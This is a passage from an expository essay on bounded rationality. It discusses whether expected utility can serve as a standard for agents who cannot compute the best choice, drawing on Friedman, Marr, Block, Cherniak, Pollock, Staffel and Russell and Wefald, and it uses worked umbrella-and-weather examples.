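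So the wording of the advice to maximize expected utility matters. Buchak distinguishes two versions. The first tells someone to maximize the expectation of the utility function she has, and the second tells her to have preferences that maximize the expectation of some utility function or other. Only the second is equivalent to satisfying the axioms, and a person can comply with it by following rules without consulting a utility. Those who think utility merely summarizes preferences can make sense of only the second version. Those who think it measures something real, such as strength of desire, can also hold people to the first, though having desires of various strengths is not the same as doing arithmetic with them.

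### "As if" explanations and Marr's levels

The economist Milton Friedman used a similar idea to defend theories about how people and firms actually behave. One of his examples is an expert billiard player. An observer could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he calculates each one from the mathematics of how the balls travel. The player does not make these calculations, but he would not be an expert unless he somehow got much the same results. Friedman thought that firms behave as if they had calculated how to maximize their returns, because those that fall too far short of the maximum tend to go out of business, though their managers might really be guided by habit or even chance.

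Friedman thought such a theory should be judged by whether it predicts well enough for the purpose at hand, not by whether managers recognize themselves in it. But he also thought that a theory has to include the circumstances in which it works. A theory that treats falling objects as if they were in a vacuum, for example, works well for a compact ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather.

Expected utility has a mixed record on this test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that economists use it to predict choices even where it may not model the psychology accurately, and that its predictions are wrong in many real situations. It fails, for example, when people respond differently to the two descriptions of the same disease programme.

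David Marr, who studied vision, had a different reason for describing behaviour before mechanism. He thought an algorithm is easier to understand when one knows what problem it solves. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations* (Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) sets out the three levels at which Marr thought scientists should explain a mental capacity. At the computational level, where he advised starting, they identify which function from inputs to outputs the capacity carries out and why that function is appropriate. At the algorithmic level, they identify the steps that compute it. At the implementational level, they explain how something physical, such as a brain, performs those steps.

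In the umbrella case, the computational level covers the mapping from sky and barometer to choice, and the algorithmic level covers whether the person uses a table, a calculation or a rule. The implementational level might involve neurons, or a card in a coat pocket. These levels match the agent function, the agent program and the physical machine only loosely, because Russell and Subramanian define an architecture as a way of running programs, which could be made of anything.

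Representation theorems, Friedman's defence and Marr's computational level all let a theorist describe choices without describing thought, but they involve different claims. A representation theorem is a mathematical result about agents whose preferences satisfy its axioms, so someone whose preferences violate them is not a counterexample. Friedman's claim is about the world, and it would be wrong about Ruth if she regularly left her umbrella at home on dark mornings when the air pressure was falling.

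A theory at Marr's computational level can be wrong even if it fits every choice on record. Van Rooij and colleagues point out that many functions agree on any limited set of observations, and at most one of them correctly predicts all the rest. Marr also thought the mechanism still had to be explained, whereas Friedman thought an economist didn't need to explain it.

### Rationality inside the agent

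A long tradition in philosophy holds that none of these descriptions captures what makes someone rational. Icard calls this conception mentalistic. It restricts rationality to creatures with a faculty of reason, a set of mental states and processes that, as Ralph Wedgwood describes it, typically includes beliefs and desires. In T. M. Scanlon's words, these creatures can "recognize, assess, and be moved by reasons". On this view, how rational they are depends on how well those states and processes work.

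Philosophers in this tradition disagree about what working well involves. Some require people to respond to the right reasons, such as evidence for a belief or a promise to do something. Others require a person's attitudes to fit together, so that someone who has decided to go to Paris is under pressure to work out how to get there.

Icard contrasts the tradition with behaviouristic approaches, which look for consistency among the preferences an agent's choices reveal and treat the causes of those choices as a black box. They can cover animals whose minds may be very unlike human ones. He also describes a "thin" conception, on which being rational means acting and deliberating in whatever way best serves the agent's good. On this conception, the probabilities and utilities used to judge an agent need not be the agent's own.

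Someone who looks only at behaviour can explain what is wrong when an agent chooses correctly by luck, although such cases seem to favour the mentalist. Ivy makes the right choice on a dark morning out of daily habit, whatever the sky looks like. The same habit gives her the wrong choice on clear, steady mornings, so her agent function is wrong even though her choice on the dark morning was right.

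The behaviourist has more trouble with a case in which Ivy is luckier. Suppose she finds a card in an old coat that lists the four kinds of morning, with "take" or "leave" beside each. Whoever wrote it tossed a coin for every line. Only one of the sixteen possible cards gives the right choice every time, and Ivy happens to have found it. She follows it without asking why. Her choices are now right on every kind of morning, but the reasons for taking an umbrella played no part in what the card says or in her decision to follow it.

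Suppose Ruth does her calculations on Sunday and copies the answers onto a card of her own. On Monday she and Ivy do exactly the same thing. A mentalist can still credit Ruth with responding to reasons, because her reasoning explains what is on her card. So the view need not require people to deliberate at the moment they act.

The behaviourist can reply that the two women differ in what they would do if things changed. If the umbrella became heavier, Ruth would write a new card, while Ivy would keep using the old one. To make the disagreement clear, we need two agents who would behave alike in every circumstance and differ only internally.

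In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He imagines programmers selecting and storing every possible conversation of up to an hour between a person and a machine in which the machine sounds like an ordinary, sensible person. At each turn, the machine searches for a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and produces the next line. It could chat for an hour as well as a person could. Block concludes that the machine is not intelligent, although it and an intelligent being could match in everything they did and would have done.

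The case threatens any definition of intelligence by behaviour alone, including the one Block attributes to the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Not everyone accepts that the machine's processing is what makes it unintelligent. One can argue instead that it is unintelligent because its conversation is not its own, just as a suitor's poetry is not his own when a friend whispers him every line. This reply also partly abandons judging by behaviour alone, since it requires knowing where the words come from.

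The umbrella table is a tiny version of Block's machine. Its choices are right, but a mentalist would deny that it is rational, because it has no beliefs and responds to no reasons. These verdicts are compatible because the first is about the choices and the second is about the mechanism that produced them. Psychologism about intelligence therefore does not count against expected utility as a criterion of choice. But anyone applying the criterion still needs some facts about the agent. Whether Omar's choice was a mistake depended on whether he had seen the barometer, and his behaviour alone did not settle which beliefs to attribute to him.

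Even the description of a behaviour may depend on what is going on in the agent's mind. Block observes that the same movements could be a throw or a dance to shake off ants, depending on their mental cause. Similarly, someone who picks up an umbrella may be guarding against rain or returning it to a friend, and a theorist has to know which before judging whether the choice was right.

Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if conversations were only a hundred words long, with ten sensible choices for each word, the machine would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ of them, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So if a real agent behaves well across a wide enough range of situations, that is evidence that it is doing something other than looking up answers.

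### The process behind "as if"

The limits on real agents also affect what theorists can explain by calling behaviour "as if" rational. In the 1990s the psychologist John Anderson proposed a method called rational analysis. A researcher specifies the goals of a mental capacity and the environment it is suited to, makes minimal assumptions about its computational limits, works out which behaviour would be optimal, and tests that prediction against what people do. Many of the functions researchers derive this way are intractable, meaning no procedure can compute them in a realistic time for every input.

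Two other psychologists, Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, argued that this does no harm because the optimal function is a tool for the theorist. In their view, people need only successful algorithms to behave well and don't have to calculate optimal behaviour, just as a bird can fly without understanding aerodynamics. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that if people do produce the outputs of an intractable function, some process must produce them, and calling the calculation "as if" does not explain what that process is.

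They consider several meanings of the phrase. It might mean that the brain gets the result by a physical process other than computation. Some researchers have claimed that soap bubbles and folding proteins solve intractable problems quickly, but these claims have not held up. It might also mean that the calculation is unconscious and looks nothing like the sums a statistician would write down. The same limit would apply, because intractability rules out every fast procedure.

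Even if evolution or learning shaped a mental capacity, the mind still has to compute an answer for each new input unless every answer was stored in advance. Van Rooij and colleagues think such complete storage is very unlikely for most mental capacities. People can understand an unlimited number of sentences, for example, including ones nobody has met before. Even for the umbrella decision, a complete table would need more than a billion entries if there were thirty yes-or-no signs of rain instead of two.

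Chater and Oaksford also mention rules of thumb, and many psychologists would say that people use heuristics, procedures that save effort by leaving something out. But a heuristic for an intractable function gives different answers from that function on some inputs, so it computes a different function. In Omar's smaller case, suppose a psychologist claims that Omar computes the prescribed function and that he does it with his rule about clouds. The psychologist then has to predict that Omar will both take the umbrella and leave it on a clear, falling morning, so at least one of the claims is false.

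The remaining possibility is that people approximate the optimal answer within some definite margin. Their answer might resemble the optimal one, be worth nearly as much, or have a high probability of being the same. Van Rooij and colleagues cite results showing that, for many of the functions that rational analysis uses, these kinds of approximation are intractable too. Some functions are exceptions, but van Rooij and colleagues think the theorist must show that a particular function is one of them.

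This objection applies to the claim that people's behaviour matches an intractable function in general. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that such a function can be a useful working hypothesis, but they think researchers must eventually identify the function people actually compute. The objection doesn't affect expected utility as a criterion or the representation theorems, which imply nothing about how people arrive at their preferences.

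They suggest a way to do this that still gives "as if" a meaning. A function may be intractable over all possible inputs but tractable over those that people normally meet, just as birds can fly well in ordinary weather without being expected to manage in an extreme storm. A researcher can therefore limit the inputs to a plausible normal range, check whether the restricted function is tractable, and revise the theory if it is not. Within that range people behave as if they were computing the original function, though their behaviour may look quite different outside it.

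Omar's behaviour has a normal range of this sort. He chooses as if he were using both the sky and the barometer, except on clear mornings when the barometer is falling. He does so on nine mornings in ten at home, but only seven in ten on the coast. A theorist who knew only that Omar usually behaves as if he maximizes expected utility could record the change after he moved, but would need to know his rule to predict it.

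## When the best choice cannot be computed

The objection that van Rooij and colleagues raised about intractable functions does not rule out expected utility as a criterion. But if a person cannot work out which option has the highest expected utility, it is unclear in what sense she ought to choose it.

### Counting the possibilities

The philosopher John Pollock argued that people cannot choose their plans by comparing all the possible ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* illustrates his argument with an ordinary week, in which someone might make 300 decisions. If each decision has only two options, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible plans, or about 10⁹⁰. For comparison, Pollock's *Against Optimality* cites an estimate that the universe contains 10⁷⁸ elementary particles. The count of plans also leaves out contingency plans, such as calling a taxi if the car won't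 start.

Checking beliefs for consistency leads to similar numbers. A set of n independent propositions has 2ⁿ possible combinations of true and false, and a truth table, the standard method of checking, has a line for each. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988) imagined a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton. It would check fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines in 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, while the table for 138 propositions has more than 3 × 10⁴¹.

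Cherniak's figure for 140 beliefs, about 1.4 × 10⁴², is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of lines in the truth table. The encyclopedia entry gives this figure but mistakenly describes it as the number of pairs of beliefs. There are only 9,730 pairs, and a person checking one a minute could finish them in about a month of working days. Checking pairs would not be enough to show that the beliefs are consistent, because three beliefs can contradict each other even when any two of them can be true together. For example, someone might believe that her umbrella is either in the hall or on the train, that it is not in the hall, and that it is not on the train.

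A problem with a huge number of possibilities can still be easy. If the 300 decisions in a week have no effect on one another, a person can find the best plan by making 300 separate comparisons. In a more surprising example from Pollock, a table holds 300 blocks, and each has a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Removing a block earns 100 dollars, and pushing a button costs 2. Each block has an even chance of being greasy. The arm always succeeds with a clean block but only one time in ten with a greasy one. The player can push a button up to 300 times, and between pushes she can pay a dollar to see which blocks are left.

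The blocks can be in 2⁶⁰⁰ states, since each is on or off the table and greasy or clean. Yet everyone Pollock tried this on quickly found the best plan, which is to push each button once and never look. The first push of any button is worth 0.55 × 100 − 2 = 53 dollars on average, while a second push for a block that turned out to be greasy is worth only 0.1 × 100 − 2 = 8. None of the planning programs Pollock had surveyed could solve it. Showing that a problem is really hard therefore requires ruling out shortcuts like the one these people found.

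### What it means for a problem to be NP-hard

Computer scientists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. When the number of beliefs, n, rises from 10 to 140, n² rises from 100 to 19,600, but 2ⁿ rises from 1,024 to 1.4 × 10⁴².

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. If someone claims that 140 beliefs are consistent and supplies a line of the truth table on which they are all true, anybody can confirm it quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a quick check of this sort. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient procedure for solving it would give an efficient procedure for every problem in NP. Checking beliefs for consistency is NP-hard. Nobody has found an efficient procedure for any NP-hard problem. Most computer scientists think that none exists, but as the Stanford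 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes, this is still a conjecture. It is usually written P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that can be solved efficiently.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases as inputs grow. It does not imply that any particular set of 140 beliefs is infeasible to check, and existing programs solve many practical consistency problems with far more propositions. Cherniak's proton-speed computer would fail because it checks every line of the truth table.

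Calculating probabilities is also NP-hard. Suppose Ruth wants to know the chance of rain from thirty yes-or-no facts about the weather, too many for a complete table. A Bayesian network avoids the table by recording only which facts depend directly on which others, and how strongly. If each fact depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers. Ruth can write those down, but she still has to use them to calculate the chance of rain given what she has observed.

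Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this calculation is NP-hard in general. One can see why by turning a consistency problem into a network. A separate coin toss determines whether each simple proposition is true, other parts of the network determine whether each belief holds, and a final part is true only if all the beliefs hold. The probability that the final part is true is above zero if and only if the beliefs are consistent. Anyone who could efficiently calculate probabilities in every network could therefore efficiently check any set of beliefs for consistency.

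Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation does not remove the difficulty. Always answering 0.5 keeps the error to at most 0.5, but guaranteeing any smaller fixed margin for every network and every observation is NP-hard. Such a guarantee would help because, given that all the beliefs hold, the probability that the first proposition is true is 1 if it has to be true and 0 if it has to be false. An approximation with an error below 0.5 is enough to distinguish these cases. Going through the propositions one by one would then produce truth values that make all the beliefs true, if such values exist. Neither result covers networks with a simple structure, such as a chain, where even exact calculation is quick.

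A person may not need an accurate probability to choose an option. With utilities of 8, 10 and 0, Ruth only has to know whether the chance of rain is above or below 0.2. Liu (2026), in the preprint *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, studies the problem of making the choice rather than estimating a probability. Liu's decision maker knows how a signal is produced but is not given its probability in each state. An investor, for example, may understand how a firm's accounts, managers' decisions and auditors produce a financial report without knowing how probable this exact report would be if the firm were failing.

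Liu proves that, unless one option is best in every state, no efficient procedure can find the option with the highest expected utility for every such process and every signal. The proof assumes a conjecture that follows from P ≠ NP. The theorem applies to Ruth because whether she is better off taking an umbrella depends on the weather. A signal can bring the chance of rain arbitrarily close to 0.2, and then a tiny difference in likelihoods decides which option is better.

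Settling for a nearly optimal choice doesn't help if the guarantee has to hold after every signal. Ivy, who always takes her umbrella, gets 8 when the highest available expected utility is either 8 or 10, so she gets at least 80 per cent of it whatever she observes. Liu shows that if P ≠ NP, no efficient deterministic procedure can guarantee a larger share. The theorem requires positive utilities, so we assume a soaking is worth slightly more than 0.

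But this guarantee covers every process that could generate a signal, including contrived ones. Liu finds that when there are few enough possible signals, a person can do nearly as well as possible on average by simulating the process many times and recording which option did best after each signal. A sky and a barometer together give only four possible signals.

### Which "can" does "ought" imply?

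The results make it very likely that bounded agents will sometimes miss the best option no matter how they think. Whether this counts against expected utility as a criterion depends on the principle that "ought" implies "can".

1. If an agent ought to do something, she can do it.
2. If expected utility is the right criterion, a bounded agent ought always to choose the option with the highest expected utility.
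3. In some problems, a bounded agent cannot do that.
4. So expected utility is not the right criterion for bounded agents.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports the first premise with an example in which a ten-ton truck has pinned Abe to the ground. Beth cannot lift the truck, so it seems false that she ought to. Here "can" refers to physical ability, and in this sense the third premise is false, because an agent can perform every option in her decision table. The person betting on a remote digit of π can say any digit, including the correct one, and a chess player can physically make the winning move.

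The third premise is true only if "can" means something like having a reliable way of doing it. A burglar who doesn't know the combination can turn the dial to each of its numbers, but in this sense he can't open the safe, and the chess player can't make the winning move. But then the first premise must use "can" in the same sense, and Beth's case no longer supports it, because nobody thinks the truck is an option she has merely failed to identify.

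Some philosophers accept the more demanding principle anyway. The encyclopedia quotes Paul Thagard, who held that principles of reasoning should not require "inferential performance which exceeds the general psychological abilities of human beings". Expected utility theory gives them some support. Under the theory, the burglar isn't irrational for failing to dial a combination he has no means of knowing, so a critic can fairly ask why the bettor is irrational for failing to name a digit she has no time to compute. A defender of the theory can answer that the bettor's information already settles the digit. That difference is real, but the answer doesn't explain why it should matter to someone with ten seconds to place a bet.

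Thagard's version also leaves unclear whose abilities count. Ruth can work out more with a pencil than in her head, and still more with a computer. A phone today may take a second to find a chess move that no player could have found in 1950. It would be odd to say that the move has become better, but less odd to say that players with a phone to consult can now be at fault for missing it. So the principle fits judgements about fault better than judgements about which option is best.

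"Always" is also ambiguous. If a person spent the whole week on any one of her 300 decisions, she might get it right, but she cannot spend the whole week on each of them. So she may be able to choose correctly in any one decision without being able to do so in all of them. This is a reason not to demand perfection over the whole week, but it is not a reason to think that, in any given decision, she should have chosen something other than the best option.

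### Standards that people cannot meet

One can also reject the second premise by treating expected utility as a measure of choices rather than a demand. Richard Feldman and Earl Conee took a similar position about belief in a 1985 defence of evidentialism, the view that the justified attitude towards a claim is the one that fits the person's evidence. The encyclopedia quotes their remark that "some standards are met only by going beyond normal human limits".

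Feldman and Conee gave three examples. In one, a person's evidence supports an attitude that she is psychologically unable to form. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a mother, Belinda, who cannot bring herself to assess the evidence that her son committed a crime. Believing that he is guilty still seems to be the justified attitude. The other two examples are teachers who set a standard for an A that most students cannot reach, and standards of artistic excellence that normal people cannot meet.

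According to the entry, somebody can probably meet the standard in each of the last two examples. A teacher would be unreasonable to give an A only for proving that 0 = 1, since no student could do it. In Belinda's case, a juror with no attachment to her son could assess the evidence. But in a large enough problem, perhaps nobody can work out the best choice. A claim about justified belief also may not carry over to action, according to the entry.

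Chess analysis is a better example for defenders of expected utility. Players use computers to find their mistakes, including moves that no human would have improved on at the board. They learn from these mistakes without thinking they were stupid to make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly uses arithmetic to illustrate the difference between a standard and a method. Peano's axioms are the normative standard for both children and adults, but a teacher needs different methods for each and would not teach a seven-year-old the axioms.

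Other defenders compare the perfectly rational agent to an idealization in physics. Physicists can learn how force, mass and acceleration are related from models that omit friction and air resistance. On this view, a philosopher can begin with an agent that has no limits on memory or computation, then judge real people by how closely they approach it. Ideal agents may also help us identify a better response. If a child falls off a pier and an onlooker freezes from stress, we can imagine someone who felt no stress and see that it would have been better to act at once.

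The analogy with leaving out friction in physics is weaker than it looks. Physicists add friction later and regard the result as a better model, whereas many philosophers treat the unlimited agent as the final standard. An agent with no limits also might not reason at all, since it would already have every conclusion. In *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, the philosopher of science Clifford Hooker (1994) distinguishes idealizations that only simplify quantities, and so are reversible, from degenerate ones that are not reversible. Leaving out friction seems reversible, because a physicist can put a little back and calculate the difference. A theory of an agent that knows everything its beliefs imply does not include memory or deliberation, so it has no quantity one could adjust to make the agent slightly forgetful.

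This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use expected utility theory as a starting point for explaining how people think. But leaving out the effort of ranking Ruth's options doesn't make the ranking inaccurate, unless that effort is part of what she is choosing.

### Cherniak's minimal rationality

*Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) asks how rational a creature must be to have beliefs and desires. Cherniak rejects ideal rationality as a requirement for having them, rather than as a standard for good choices. The paper begins with a story in which Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and the opponent reveals the hiding place by rushing to save the photograph. Holmes could predict this only by assuming that the opponent believed fire would destroy the photograph, wanted to keep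 it, and would act accordingly.

Predictions like this require some rationality, but Cherniak argued that they cannot require perfect rationality. If an agent had to take every action that seemed appropriate given its beliefs and desires in order to count as having beliefs, then anyone who was ever forgetful or careless would have none, and Holmes could not have predicted anything. But if an agent need not act on its beliefs at all, then attributing beliefs to it gives no reason to expect one action over another. Cherniak called our limited cognitive capacity and time the "finitary predicament", and he thought that even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would still be in it.

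Cherniak concluded that an agent must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that seem appropriate given its beliefs and desires. It must also avoid attempting too many inappropriate ones, because otherwise something that behaved at random would eventually qualify. Similarly, an agent must be able to draw some, but not necessarily all, of the useful conclusions that follow from its beliefs. For example, someone who believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that she is standing below the dam could usefully conclude that she is in danger. Someone who spent her time deducing "p and p" from "p" would not qualify as an agent. An agent cannot choose all its inferences by further inference, since that would start a regress. Cherniak thought that mostly unconscious mechanisms select them, and that evolution or learning could have shaped these mechanisms.

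In his later book, Cherniak applied the condition to consistency. An agent needs to remove some of its inconsistent beliefs some of the time. A human who tried to remove them all would be irrational, because there are usually better things to do.

Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson had argued that it is hard to make sense of attributing inconsistent beliefs to anyone. If Albert believes p, which implies q, and also believes that q is false, no possible world matches his beliefs. Cherniak replied that people who are minimally rational need not be any less intelligible for falling short of ideal rationality. Everyday practice seems to support him, since people routinely attribute beliefs to friends who contradict themselves.

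Anthony Appiah had the opposite worry, that Cherniak's conditions are too weak. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who removed a few inconsistencies every Tuesday would satisfy the condition on consistency, though something is plainly wrong with reasoning that way. Cherniak's theory of feasible inferences demands more of people when the relevant information is readily available in memory. But the theory describes a typical human memory, so it doesn't settle whether Alice has to make an inference that is obvious to her but not to most people. *The Universality of Logic* objects to making so much depend on the facts about a particular creature. It holds that certain logical abilities belong to every rational creature, so a theory that counts those abilities as too difficult couldn't describe a rational creature.

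Hoek's *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* explains why it is hard to find a standard between perfect rationality and none at all. A perfectly rational agent would believe everything that follows from its beliefs, but a person can believe that a box holds thirteen cartons of a dozen eggs without believing that it holds 156 eggs. Requiring people to believe only the direct consequences of their beliefs does not solve the problem, because those consequences have direct consequences of their own, and a long enough chain of easy steps can reach very remote conclusions. Hoek therefore counts a step as direct only if it takes no effort, such as going from "tigers and zebras have stripes" to "tigers have stripes". He objects that theories which define these steps by the form of sentences leave the boundary arbitrary or vague, and proposes instead to treat beliefs as answers to questions,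 connected by their subject matter.

Even a precise boundary between having beliefs and lacking them would not replace expected utility. Omar would count as having beliefs about the weather whether or not he takes his umbrella on a clear morning when the air pressure is falling, so the boundary could not settle whether he should take it.

### Pollock's case against optimal plans

Pollock disagreed with the criterion itself. In *Thinking about Acting*, he asked what he should do given his actual cognitive limitations, not what an ideal agent should do. In *Against Optimality*, he started from the claim that decision theory is wrong to evaluate actions one at a time. Suppose someone has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a one-ton truck. The single trip with the highest expected utility may be one that carries both metals and risks breaking the springs. But if there is time for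 two trips, it may be better to take the gold first and then the silver. Neither trip in that plan is the best single action, so Pollock concluded that people should choose between plans.

A defender of the usual theory can reply that the value of taking the gold alone includes the chance to come back for the silver. Taking the gold alone may then be the best single action. But the driver then can't evaluate what she does now without considering what she will do later, so she still has to plan.

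Pollock next argued that there is usually no best plan. One of his examples is an office robot that has to deliver a document to either of two offices. Suppose delivering it to the first office is worth 10 and delivering it to the second is worth 9. If recharging the battery is worth 4, a plan to deliver to the second office and then recharge is worth 13, which beats only delivering to the first. A plan to deliver to the first office and then recharge is worth 14, and adding another useful errand would make a still better plan. If a plan is acceptable only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, then no plan of limited scope is acceptable.

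The series ends only with what Pollock called a universal plan, which covers everything the agent will do for the rest of its existence. Nobody can construct one. An agent that distinguished only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would need instructions for 2³⁰⁰ situations, and people notice far more than 300 features. The blocks puzzle shows that an agent can sometimes find a good plan without considering most of these situations, but Pollock thought it preposterous to expect any agent to find a complete plan for the real world.

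Pollock therefore proposed what he called locally global planning. The agent keeps a master plan, which combines all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. It looks for small changes and adopts one if it raises the expected value of the whole master plan. Suppose that recharging a battery is normally worth 4, but the agent already plans to replace the battery tomorrow, so recharging today is worth only 1. If stopping to recharge would also delay a delivery at a loss of 2, adding the stop would lower the master plan's expected value by 1, so the agent leaves it out. The process has no natural end, because the agent can always look for another improvement. Pollock acknowledged a likeness to Simon's satisficing, since the master plan only has to be good enough for the time being.

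Someone who improves a plan one change at a time can get stuck with a plan that could be better. Suppose that taking a new job would lower the value of someone's master plan by 3 because of the journey to work, and moving house would lower it by 2 because the new house is far from her present job. Doing both would raise it by 6. If she considers the changes separately, she will reject each of them. She could consider them together, but if she considers every combination of possible changes, the number of options is again astronomical. It also isn't clear that she has to give up maximizing, because choosing the best of the few plans that have occurred to her is still maximizing, over a shorter list.

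Pollock's argument shows that having a higher expected value than every rival is not enough to make a local plan the best, but he still uses expected value to compare master plans. A universal plan with the highest expected value might exist even if no one could find it. One could then accept his planning method as a procedure for bounded agents and keep expected utility as the criterion for assessing the plans it produces.

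### Whether it helps to come closer

If people cannot reach the ideal, it seems natural to tell them to get as close as they can. On this view, a reflective adult who checks more of her beliefs than a child does is more rational than the child. In *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), the philosopher Julia Staffel asks why it is better to be less incoherent if one is going to be incoherent anyway. She answers that approximating the ideal can bring some of its benefits, if it is done in the right way.

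Suppose a forecaster believes to degree 0.5 that tomorrow will be dry and to degree 0.1 that it will rain, though the two should add up to 1. If she treats these degrees as fair prices, she will sell for 0.5 a bet that pays 1 if the day is dry, and for 0.1 a bet that pays 1 if it rains. She takes in 0.6 and must pay out 1 whatever the weather, so she loses 0.4. We can measure how inaccurate her beliefs are by squaring each one's distance from the truth (1 for what happens and 0 for what does not) and adding the squares. The nearest coherent beliefs are 0.7 and 0.3, found by adding 0.2 to each of hers.

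| Belief in dry | Belief in rain | Certain loss | Inaccuracy if dry | Inaccuracy if rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 1.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Going halfway removes half the certain loss and makes her more accurate whether or not it rains. But the direction of the change matters. If she raised only her belief in rain, from 0.1 to 0.5, her beliefs would be coherent, but her inaccuracy on a dry day would rise from 0.26 to 0.50.

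More coherent beliefs can also lead to a worse choice, even when the forecaster moves in the right direction. Suppose the evidence supports a 0.1 chance of rain, and she believes in a dry day to degree 0.5 and in rain to degree 0.05. If she uses these numbers as weights, leaving the umbrella scores 5 and taking it scores 4.4, so she leaves it. This is the right choice, because on the evidence leaving it is worth 9 and taking it is worth 8. The nearest coherent beliefs are 0.725 and 0.275. With those, leaving scores 7.25 and taking scores 8, so she takes the umbrella, which is worth 1 less on the evidence. Her original beliefs were both too low, but her choice depended only on their ratio, which was nearly right.

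Finding the nearest coherent beliefs is easy when there are only two. With many connected beliefs, it is at least as hard as checking them for consistency, because a person who is certain of 140 things is coherent only if all of them can be true together. So a bounded agent may also have no efficient way to follow the advice to get as close to coherence as possible.

Copying an ideal agent's methods is riskier still. In *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?* (2017), Staffel argued that non-ideal thinkers do not always get the best results by forming new beliefs by the rules that suit an ideal thinker. The same is true of practical choices. A perfect chess player might sacrifice its queen because it can see a forced win twelve moves later. If an ordinary player makes the same sacrifice but cannot find the next eleven moves, she will probably lose, even though the sacrifice was the best move available.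 She would have done better with a weaker move that she knew how to follow up.

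## Deciding how much to think

A chess player who cannot search every line of play has to decide how many to search. With another minute, the player might find a better move, but would have less time for the rest of the game. The player is making a metalevel decision, which is a decision about how, or how long, to deliberate about another decision. Its options have uncertain results and use up time, so expected utility seems to apply to it too.

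In 1971, Good distinguished type I rationality, which is ordinary maximizing, from type II rationality. He defined type II rationality as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian).

Savage had suspected that including the effort of thinking in the calculation would lead to paradox, and the proposal does have two problems. The rules of probability imply that thinking is never worth anything, and deciding how much to think also takes thought.

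### The value of a computation

In work published between 1989 and 1991, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated a computation as an action that changes what the agent believes about its other options. They defined the value of a computation as

the expected value of the best option after computing
− the value of the option now judged best
− the cost of computing.

Suppose Ruth must choose between A and B. Option A pays 10. Option B pays 13 if a certain large number is prime and 5 if it is not, and she gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. Option B is then worth 9 on average, so if she chooses now, she takes A and gets 10. If she checks the number first, she will take B when it is prime and A when it is not, for an average of 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 10 = 11.5. If checking costs less than 1.5, she should do it.

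The same arithmetic gave a perfect weather forecast a value of 1.4. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) also relates the value of computation to the older theory of the value of information. A computation, like a piece of information, has value only if it might change the choice. If the number is prime, checking makes Ruth switch to B and gain 3. If it isn't, she takes A, as she would have without checking.

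The value of checking depends on how likely she thinks it is that the number is prime.

| Chance that the number is prime | Best choice without checking | Value of that choice | Average after checking, before cost | Gain from checking, before cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 10 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | A | 10 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.625 | A or B | 10 | 11.875 | 1.875 |
| 0.9 | B | 12.2 | 12.7 | 0.5 |

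Checking is worth most when the two options look equally good to her, even though one of them must be better by at least 3. It is worth much less in an example from the economist Barton Lipman's *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991). An agent can take $100 or a gamble that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. Only about one in 1,150 numbers of that length is prime, so if someone picked the number at random, the gamble is worth about $199.83, and checking would add only about nine cents. A computer could do the check in seconds, but it isn't worth doing by hand.

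An agent can also think a little without settling the question. Suppose Ruth has a quick test that every prime number passes, but that other numbers also pass with probability 0.2. Using the test takes 0.2 off her payoff, and a full check takes off 0.9. Her number will pass the quick test with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If it passes, the chance that it is prime rises to about 0.83, and B is worth about 11.67. If it fails, she takes A. With the quick test she therefore averages 11, or 10.8 after subtracting 0.2, while going straight to the full check gives her an average of 11.5 − 0.9 = 10.6. If the number passes the quick test, a full check would raise her expected value from 11.67 to 12.5. That gain of 0.83 is less than the 0.9 she would lose by checking, so she should stop and take B.

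To keep such calculations manageable, Russell and Wefald's game-playing programs estimated the value of each computation as if they would act immediately afterwards. This can make an agent stop thinking too early. Suppose B pays 13 if two large numbers are both prime or both not prime, and 5 otherwise. Each number has an independent half chance of being prime, and checking one costs 0.5. After checking one number, Ruth would still think B had a half chance of paying 13, so the first check seems to lose her 0.5. But the two checks together would raise her expected payoff by 1.5 and cost only 1. If she skips the first check for that reason, she makes the same mistake as the person who considered a new job and a new house separately and rejected both.

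Rough methods can still be useful. In automated machine learning, a software tool searches for the learning method that best suits a dataset. It can evaluate a method only by running it and testing the result, which takes time. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe one tool that starts with the methods that did well on earlier data, and another that determines when to stop looking for new methods and re-examine the most promising ones. They doubt that existing tools divide up the available time optimally.

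### Logical omniscience

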